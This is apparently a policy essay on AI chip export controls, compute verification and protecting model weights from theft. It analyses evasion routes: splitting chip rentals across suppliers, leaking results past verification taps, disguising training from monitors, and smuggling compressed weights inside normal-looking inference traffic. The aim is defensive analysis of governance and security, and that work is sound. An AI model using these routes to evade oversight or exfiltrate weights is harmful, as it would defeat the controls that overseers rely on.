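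BIS also maintains that much of this renting was already illegal. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says this always included chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. But BIS had previously advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" was outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past arrangements contestable.

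The new section may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access to chips. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law, and thinks it is unclear whether existing law authorises every part of the rule.

### What the limit allows

A restricted company can use up to 757 H100s at one data centre without triggering the new requirement, because each chip has a TPP of 15,832 and the limit is 12,000,000. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, the maximum is 333. By the power estimate used earlier for H200s, 757 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about one megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

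Since TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, the limit corresponds to the same theoretical speed whichever chip the customer rents. For 16-bit numbers, it is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At 40 per cent utilisation, the customer gets 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days. At that rate, reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws would take ten and a half years.

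The limit looks less strict for smaller training runs. The table also gives times for training with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed if utilisation stays the same. It includes times for training across ten separate sites, each at the limit, assuming no efficiency is lost between them.

| Training run | FLOP | One site, 16-bit | One site, 8-bit | Ten sites, 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
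| Indication of a general-purpose model, EU guidelines | 10^23 | 4 days | 2 days | 9 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 pre-training | 9.7 × 10^24 | 12 months | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| Presumption of systemic risk, EU AI Act | 10^25 | 13 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| US state laws | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years | 13 months |

A Chinese developer could therefore repeat the pre-training of one of the best open models within a year without needing a licence. Better algorithms will shorten training times. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 FLOP in two years, and a customer at the limit could do it in 39 days.

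The limit is even less effective at stopping someone from running a model with stolen weights. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on 16 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so a customer below the limit could run 47 copies of it. BIS already set the limit low compared with what large training runs use, and the AI Diffusion Rule allowed a single buyer more than twice as much each year without a licence. But a limit low enough to keep someone from running a stolen model would cover almost every business that rents AI servers.

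### Several sites, several companies

The last column of the table depends on how BIS counts. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, and the rule does not add up what each customer rents from unrelated suppliers. Under that wording, a developer could rent 757 chips from each of ten unconnected companies without any of them needing a licence under section 744.24. The older majority-use test might still apply to a small data centre that rents most of its capacity to the developer.

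If the developer trained one model on all ten sites at once, the sites would be sharing a workload over digital connections, and BIS could argue that this links them. But the developer's own software would connect the sites, and each operator would see only its own 757 chips. The developer also may not need to link the sites, since it could use some for experiments and others to serve customers, and these activities take up much of an AI company's compute.

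Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule also does not clearly settle whether to add up the chips rented by different restricted customers at one site. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 chips in the same building, they exceed the limit only when counted together. The rule's text uses the plural, "companies", which favours adding. A cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together, which would make the rule stricter for honest operators than for a developer who spreads its orders around.

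A company should not be able to avoid the rule by splitting into subsidiaries, because they all have the same ultimate parent. The rule also covers a nominally independent front company that rents chips on behalf of a Chinese developer, but this is hard to detect because the evidence consists of ownership records and contracts in several countries.

### Smuggling, Megaspeed and rented chips

Because smuggling is hidden, estimates of its scale span a wide range. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate is nearly three times the number of chips needed for a two-month training run of 10^26 FLOP, although the chips presumably went to many separate buyers.

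Prosecutions show how the illegal chip trade works, but not how large it is. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips.

The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating the company in 2024. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not supply. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

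BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. By then the case had become a political scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China rejects the spying allegation. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of Alibaba, which had provided Megaspeed with financing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and says it will challenge the listing. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

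The listing is weaker evidence of smuggling than a conviction would be, because BIS needs to find only a significant risk of diversion. The case is better evidence of how quickly companies and regulators act. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed about a month after the request for records, and BIS took another seventeen months to extend the cutoff to all other suppliers. Even then, the listing's scope was disputed. *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, in Gulf News, reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the listing lacked the usual footnote extending it to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made.

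There is clearer evidence of renting. After the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Some of those chips probably went on to China. But National Law Review points out that Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could rent where they were, as the law then seemed to allow. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand, which fits this pattern, though Moonshot may have used smuggled chips instead of rented ones. If the new rule stops large rentals, smuggling will become more attractive.

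### The bills in Congress

BIS can rewrite its own rules, as the reversals since January 2025 show. Several bills would put chip controls into statute, where an administration could not easily relax them. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three of these bills in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed.

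For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H200. Lau and colleagues describe an earlier revision that would have made the ban permanent. The act also contains provisions against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to The Standard, it would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules.

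The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the chipmaking machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to China. American officials would negotiate first, and the administration would then have to impose the controls extraterritorially. The current text no longer bans the companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but they would need American permission to do so. The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track chips sent abroad.

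The Remote Access Security Act, which is not among the three, has passed the House of Representatives. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would extend BIS's authority to foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act could supply part of the missing authority.

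None of this was law in early December. Congressional leaders had yet to release the final defence bill, both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century, so the prospects are good. But last year Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed at a late stage. This time Nvidia has signalled that it is open to limits on exports to American adversaries, and President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China.

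### Whether the controls buy time

Supporters of the controls argue that China cannot yet make enough chips of its own, as DeepSeek found when it tried to get them from Huawei. While the shortage lasts, a Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent a large cluster has to delay its training run, which gives governments more time to prepare for the resulting model.

Huang argued in 2025 that the controls had failed and had mainly spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. His argument has some merit. A Chinese developer that cannot rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has to buy from Huawei, which can invest the money in better chips. Developers also adapt their software to Huawei's chips, which makes them less likely to return to Nvidia if the rules change.

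But extra demand raises output only if the factories can expand, and DeepSeek's order suggests that demand for Huawei's chips already far exceeded supply. For the next few years, Chinese production probably depends more on manufacturing equipment than on orders, so the Match Act may matter more here than the remote-access rule. Over a decade, the extra investment could increase production a great deal. The controls therefore look better to someone who expects dangerous models within two or three years than to someone who expects them in ten, when Chinese chips may be plentiful and American licences will not apply to them.

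The damage to relations with other countries comes sooner. Under the new rule, a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor needs a licence for its chips, while an American-owned one next door needs only a supplier that files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers also face disruption, because another part of the rule restricts advanced chips made for designers outside a list of favoured countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has said it may use import restrictions and Entity List designations in response to countries that tolerate evasion.

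Host countries nevertheless have reasons to go along with the rule. They want Nvidia's chips, and data centres can still get them for ordinary customers. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. BIS needs this kind of help more than it did when it controlled only sales, because the records showing who is renting a chip are in the host country, and whether an operator may hand them over depends on that country's law.

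## Checking where chips are and what they compute

An export licence specifies a location and a customer, and a compute threshold specifies an amount of training. Enforcing either requires establishing where a chip is, whether it is part of a large training run, and whether its owner's account of its work is true. Each of these needs separate evidence. A chip can be at its licensed location in Johor and still be training a model for a company in Hangzhou. Even a perfect record of one data centre's work gives no information about undeclared data centres.

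### Timing a chip's reply

The cheapest way to check a location from afar is to time a message. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The random number keeps the owner from preparing the reply in advance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, and the message has to go out and back, so

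maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Timing replies to several servers gives a circle around each one, and the chip has to be where the circles overlap.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and the routers and chip add delays. If a chip is 300 km away along 450 km of cable and takes a millisecond to sign, its reply arrives after 5.5 milliseconds and the limit is 550 km. Such delays can only make the chip look further away. A quick reply to a server in Singapore can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, but a slow reply could be due to either a busy network or a smuggled chip.

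How quickly a server must reply depends on its distance from the nearest border. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a limit of 10 milliseconds is enough there. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need to reply within 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves hardly any time for detours or signing. A sophisticated owner could narrow the margin further by building a radio link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second. Against such an owner, a 10-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

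Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a worldwide system would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no new research. A version built into tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

A quick reply proves only that something holding the chip's key is nearby. MIRI warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake a location. A smuggled chip can also stay offline and never reply, so rules have to specify what happens when a chip doesn't respond. Timing checks also can't be used to identify who is renting the chip.

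### Counting chips and sealing them

Inspectors can also visit in person to compare serial numbers with a list, examine chips for tampering and install cameras. MIRI likens these visits to inspections under the START nuclear arms treaties and thinks they could begin almost immediately. Ansari agrees that the methods are ready but points out that visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them. Seals on servers and cabinets partly fill these gaps, because a broken seal shows that someone has opened the equipment. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, Cankaya treats seals as a useful extra layer but would not rely on them alone against a state.

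Inspectors do not have to see every chip. If a fraction p of the chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of a site's chips are gone, an inspector who checks a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. The inspector has to draw the sample from the manufacturer's record of what it shipped to the site, because the owner could leave the missing chips off their own list. The inspector also has to visit at short notice, before the owner can bring chips back.

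### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own checks

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip measures headed for the annual defence bill, would require some check of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that lets the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including periodic on-site audits and timed messages (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee also lists periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States.

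These options differ greatly in strength. A certificate depends on the honesty and diligence of whoever signs it. An audit on a known date catches only careless smugglers, and Rehman, who has no legal experience, objects that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits. Commerce could satisfy the act with either certificates or audits, without timing any messages.

The March text gives Commerce a year from enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible at enactment. Commerce must also write a rule within that year on reporting chips that fail the check or show signs of tampering. It then has until the end of the second year to assess stronger mechanisms, and may require them within the following two years. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.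 The May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the basic checks and the reporting rule, and one year for the assessment.

Commerce can move faster than these limits require and has reason to do so. If the stock of AI chips grows tenfold by the end of 2028, as Epoch AI forecasts, many could leave the United States and Taiwan before anyone has to check them. The final text may still differ from the committee's, although Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the three bills changed only minimally.

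In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, recalled that Nvidia's representatives privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is weak evidence because he has an interest in the act and is relying on his memory of a conversation. Nvidia's conduct since then is better evidence, at least for software checks.

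In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers install on their servers to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. It uses network delays to estimate where the chips are, but by default it does not share their locations with Nvidia or the American government (Infobae, *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube*, 2026). In early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the tool if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

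TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the tool to verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and will also check chips physically after delivery. The company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about half a per cent of the AI chips in the world's data centres. It should help when honest operators lose track of their chips or their customers move them without permission. It will probably help less against dishonest operators, because they control the servers the software runs on.

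### Signs of a large training run

A chip in the right building may still be part of a training run that its owner has not reported. A large run draws high, nearly constant power for weeks, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from a distance. Inside the building, the chips regularly exchange corrections to the model, which creates heavy traffic between them.

Utilities already meter electricity, and cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also sort jobs by their patterns of power use, memory use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But if ten of a thousand large jobs were undeclared training runs, and the classifier got 5 per cent of each kind wrong, it would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Five out of six alarms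 would then be false. Inspectors could follow up 60 alarms, but only if the owners let them look more closely.

The 95 per cent figure also comes from operators who were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone lead to false alarms. Reinforcement learning is also hard to recognise as training because the model spends much of its training time writing practice answers, which looks like ordinary inference.

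Training across distant sites also weakens the network signal. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 were on several continents and exchanged corrections only once every 38 minutes. One proposal would cap the bandwidth between a group of chips and everything outside it at 1 gigabyte per second, which would cripple ordinary training. But a single link at the cap could carry 2 terabytes, enough for a model with 2 trillion parameters, in 33 minutes. The cap would barely slow a developer who could make INTELLECT-1's method work at that scale.

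### Reports signed by the chip

Attestation lets a verifier check a chip's state through a report that the chip signs. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 during manufacture, and when the chip starts up it accepts only firmware with a valid signature. On request, the chip reports its current firmware and settings, adds a random number from the verifier to show that the report is fresh, and signs the report with its key. Cloud customers use this to check that they are sending data to a genuine chip in a protected state.

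The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. In principle, a developer could use it to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or that training had stayed below a limit, without handing over the weights. Ansari thinks this use still needs research. The H100's version protects work on a single GPU, but a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia has indicated wider support in later chips.

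Compute thresholds are set in numbers of operations, which counters on each chip could measure. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and firmware can alter their readings. Petrie has proposed adding 10,000 security blocks to each chip to meter its use and stop it when an allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against physical attack. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, expect on-chip metering to take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

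How much a verifier can trust a chip's report depends on who might want to falsify it. A company trying to avoid a licence fee will mostly try to alter software, which signed firmware already makes hard. A state can take a chip apart in a laboratory and change its circuits. Ansari argues that no state could do this economically to thousands of chips, so the hardware needs only to show signs of tampering that an inspector can find later. A state that corrupts the design or the factory is more dangerous, because every chip from the production line would then give false reports. BIS can reasonably trust the signature of an Nvidia chip in Malaysia, but the Chinese government has no reason to trust it as evidence of what American companies are doing, nor does the US government have reason to trust a Huawei chip.

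Chip attestations, replies to timed messages, signed firmware and licences that a chip must renew all rely on public-key signatures. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can produce it. If someone found a mathematical way to forge signatures without the private key, they could impersonate a chip without touching it. This would not affect physical counts of chips, power measurements or the limit that the speed of light sets on how fast a message can travel.

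In September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number and warned that 1,024-bit keys were now within reach of many organisations. This is a reason to avoid short RSA keys, but it does not break ECDSA, the scheme in Petrie's design, which rests on a different mathematical problem. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that they had restricted access to their newer cryptographic findings. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders do not have enough detail to judge whether the findings affect any signature in an AI chip. This uncertainty is a particular problem for hardware because a signature scheme built into a chip's circuits cannot be changed with a software update, as a website's can, so the chip itself would have to be replaced.

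### Re-running samples of declared work

A verifier can check what a chip computed by repeating some of the work and comparing the results. Cankaya designs such a system for the hardest case, in which a hostile state and all its companies work together to cheat, while the verifier is an equally hostile state that would like to steal their weights. The design adds equipment around existing chips and does not trust the chips at all. It works like this:

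1. A device called a network tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred of them. It computes a hash of each batch of data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and does not allow anyone to reconstruct the data.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter sends the same signal to the owner, who recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
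3. The owner keeps the data, with a log of what each part of it was.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner has to put the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, and fails the check if the data is missing or does not fit its hash.
5. Three groups of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, repeat the declared computation. They compare the result with the recorded output and check the work against the agreed rules.
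6. If all three agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides can see exactly what it contains.

The statistics are the same as for counting chips. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, hidden work on that scale would occupy about 100 chips. Those chips would need 80 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but they could run six copies of a stolen model with 2 trillion parameters. If the owner hid this much work every day and the verifier made 3,000 checks a day, the chance of escaping detection would be 5 per cent after one day and about one in 8,000 after three, provided that each check of a false record exposes it.

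Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round the result of each addition, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the chip handles at once. Two runs of the same computation can therefore differ slightly, and an owner could hide messages in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates that software can predict the rounding and reproduce it exactly. The owner has to record the hardware, the weights, the software, the division of work between chips and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Where an exact match is not available, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* sets a limit on how much information the outputs could hide. The better the declared computation predicts each output, the less an owner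 can smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

An owner could also try to send results past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming can keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, which is far easier than stopping them entirely. But even one kilobit per second carries about 60 tokens of text per second, faster than a person can read. A small team could use that rate to get answers from a model in secret, though it would be useless for exchanging corrections in a training run. Cankaya lists as unsolved the question of how much covert use a given leakage rate allows.

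Cost does not look like an obstacle. Cankaya, in *Research Note*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would add less than 0.01 per cent to its cost, while taps on the much busier links inside it would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Checking inference needs only taps around small groups of chips, but checking training needs either taps around the entire cluster or the more expensive taps inside it.

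Stock exchanges and telephone companies have used network taps for years, so many of the components exist. Nobody has yet built the complete system or had professional attackers test it, and Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft for other experts to correct. The design still lacks a way to install and power the equipment that neither side could exploit. The system also needs continuous physical guarding, and it cannot detect chips outside the boundary. A state could pass every check at its declared data centres while running a secret one, so re-running depends on a reliable count of chips.

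### What the checker learns

A check that answers a more detailed question generally has to see more. The readiness ratings below follow Ansari, except in the last row.

| Check | What the verifier sees | What it must trust | Readiness | What it reveals about the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timed replies | A signed answer and its delay | The chip's key; the timing servers | Near-term in software | Rough location of each chip |
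| Counts and seals | Serial numbers and the state of the hardware | The inspectors; the manufacturer's records | Ready now | Size and layout of the site |
| Power and network monitoring | Electricity, heat and volume of traffic | The meters; the absence of hidden supply lines | Ready for rough estimates; untested against disguise | When the chips are busy and how hard they work |
| Attestation | A signed report on the chip and its software | The chipmaker, its factories and its keys | In commercial use; not secure enough against states | Which software is running |
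| Re-running samples | Hashes and a verdict | Its own computers; simple optical parts; guards | Components exist; no complete system | Only the verdict, if nothing leaks |

The main difficulty is not obvious from the last entry. The verifier as an organisation learns only the verdict, but a computer that it built and programmed has to work with the owner's weights, code and customer data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements. The tradeoff is worst for the models that most need checking, because a developer that has spent years protecting its weights from foreign intelligence services would have to let in equipment from the governments those services work for.

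At one kilobit per second, leaking a 2-terabyte file of model weights would take about 500 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a quarter of a second, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. Cankaya therefore tolerates small leaks from the owner's servers but almost none from the room where the checking takes place, and does not let confidential data leave the building, even encrypted.

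Keeping the answer short helps protect secrets. Inspectors of nuclear warheads have worked on the same problem with information barriers, which measure a warhead's radiation and display only whether it matches the declaration. But in three decades of trying, arms control researchers have built no electronics that two rival states both trust, except some extremely simple circuits. Cankaya concludes that each side should bring its own computers and trust only those, and that the two sides should share only parts as simple as a glass splitter. Even then, a compromised machine could leak one bit each time its output was deliberately made to differ from the others', so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to accept.

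Harack and colleagues would move the checking to a data centre that both states had inspected and that ran only approved computations. A single site is easier to guard than a checking room in every data centre. But the owner would have to send its most valuable data outside its own facilities, and the two states would have to agree on where to put the site and who guards it.

Cryptography might remove the need for a shared machine. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can prove that a declared computation produced a given output without revealing the weights. But zkLLM, a system Cankaya cites, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself should take less than half a second, so the proof is nearly 2,000 times slower. Proving only a sample of computations would be more practical, since 28 such chips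 could produce 3,000 proofs a day. However, frontier models are many times larger. Most current methods also require the owner to disclose the model's architecture, and they work with whole numbers and do not reproduce the rounding of real chips.

Even a system that leaked nothing would sometimes raise false alarms. A hash can fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray, and the mismatch looks the same in each case. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let the owner cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on a series of steps for investigating a mismatch. Each step would disclose more than the last, and the series would end in a finding of error or bad faith. The last steps would presumably expose the data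 that the system was built to protect.

The three assessments differ on how long verification would take to set up, mostly because they assume different equipment. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes conditions that make verification harder, namely that developers can train across scattered sites with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature, and the development and rollout times for on-chip metering total five and a half to eight years. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, which is a design requirement and not a forecast. The system avoids the wait for new chips by putting equipment around existing ones, but every monitored site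 would then need guards and foreign inspectors.

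## Protecting stored weights from theft

A government can account for every chip in its territory and still lose control of a model if someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere. Most of the vocabulary for this risk comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each.

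### RAND's five security levels

The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less protected copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring staff.

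For each method, the experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight methods were probably out of reach for all but the top two classes, which are mainly states, so companies that worry only about criminals may never have considered them.

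Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Basic encryption, login with a second factor, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
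| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Access through restricted software, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of which the top states can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
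| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret information, eight independent layers |

These definitions are weaker than they may look. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop "most" of the operations it is meant to resist, but a state can try more than once. If a defence stops nine attempts in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A company also cannot make up for a weakness in one category with extra strength in another, since even excellent software security does not stop a cleaner from walking out with a disk.

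Each level may require more as attackers improve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. If a criminal group with good AI tools can do what only a state could do in 2024, the measures in the SL3 row will no longer stop it, and a company that has taken them all will no longer be at SL3.

### Fewer copies and encrypted chips

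Every copy of the weights is another place to steal them from, so RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored servers, starting at SL2. Limiting copies is harder for a model in use than for one in training. Developers mostly train on purpose-built clusters, but *CloakLM* (2026), a study of ways to hide weights in a chip's memory, points out that serving customers spreads a model across rented chips and shared data centres in many places. The same weights stay there through millions of requests. If a company served a model on 100,000 chips in groups of 64, the smallest installation Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3, it would have more than 1,500 copies.

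How many people should have access is more controversial. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts this number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can settle part of this dispute, because most researchers can run the experiments they need on a model and see the results without permission to read the whole file.

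Encryption protects a file on a disk or a network, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. In confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only inside its protected mode, and it has to pass attestation before it receives the key.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and that commercial products do not claim to withstand physical attacks on the chip. *AI Security Priorities* therefore proposes special hardware to protect weights in the most sensitive national security settings.

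### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights differ from most secrets in their size. A spy can photograph a document in a second, but stealing a frontier model means moving trillions of bits. If a device on the only outgoing line lets through a fixed number of bits per second, then

time to copy the file = file size in bits ÷ outgoing limit in bits per second

The 2-terabyte file of a model with 2 trillion parameters contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 megabit per second takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The last column of the table covers the case where the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size.

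| Outgoing limit | Full 2-terabyte file | Compressed to a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

The limit has to be built into hardware, because a thief who took over the servers could switch off a software limit. A hardware limit slows even a theft that nobody notices.

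Compression is a problem because a thief may accept a slightly worse model in exchange for a much smaller file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how much easier compression makes it to smuggle weights out over a network. A developer should therefore calculate the limit from the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing. The paper also considers defences in the model itself, such as making the weights harder to compress or watermarking them so that the owner could recognise a stolen copy.

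The limit also has to apply to all lines together, because the full file could leave in 18.5 days over ten lines at 1 megabit per second each. It does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so RAND's higher security levels combine it with guards, searches and a ban on personal devices near the servers.

Ordinary traffic is the hardest of these problems. One megabit per second carries about 60,000 tokens of text per second, enough to send 1,200 people 50 tokens a second each. That would suit a research department but not a public chatbot. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), companies that serve models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. An attacker who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. With a terabyte of traffic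 a day, the attacker could steal a 1-terabyte model in about a day.

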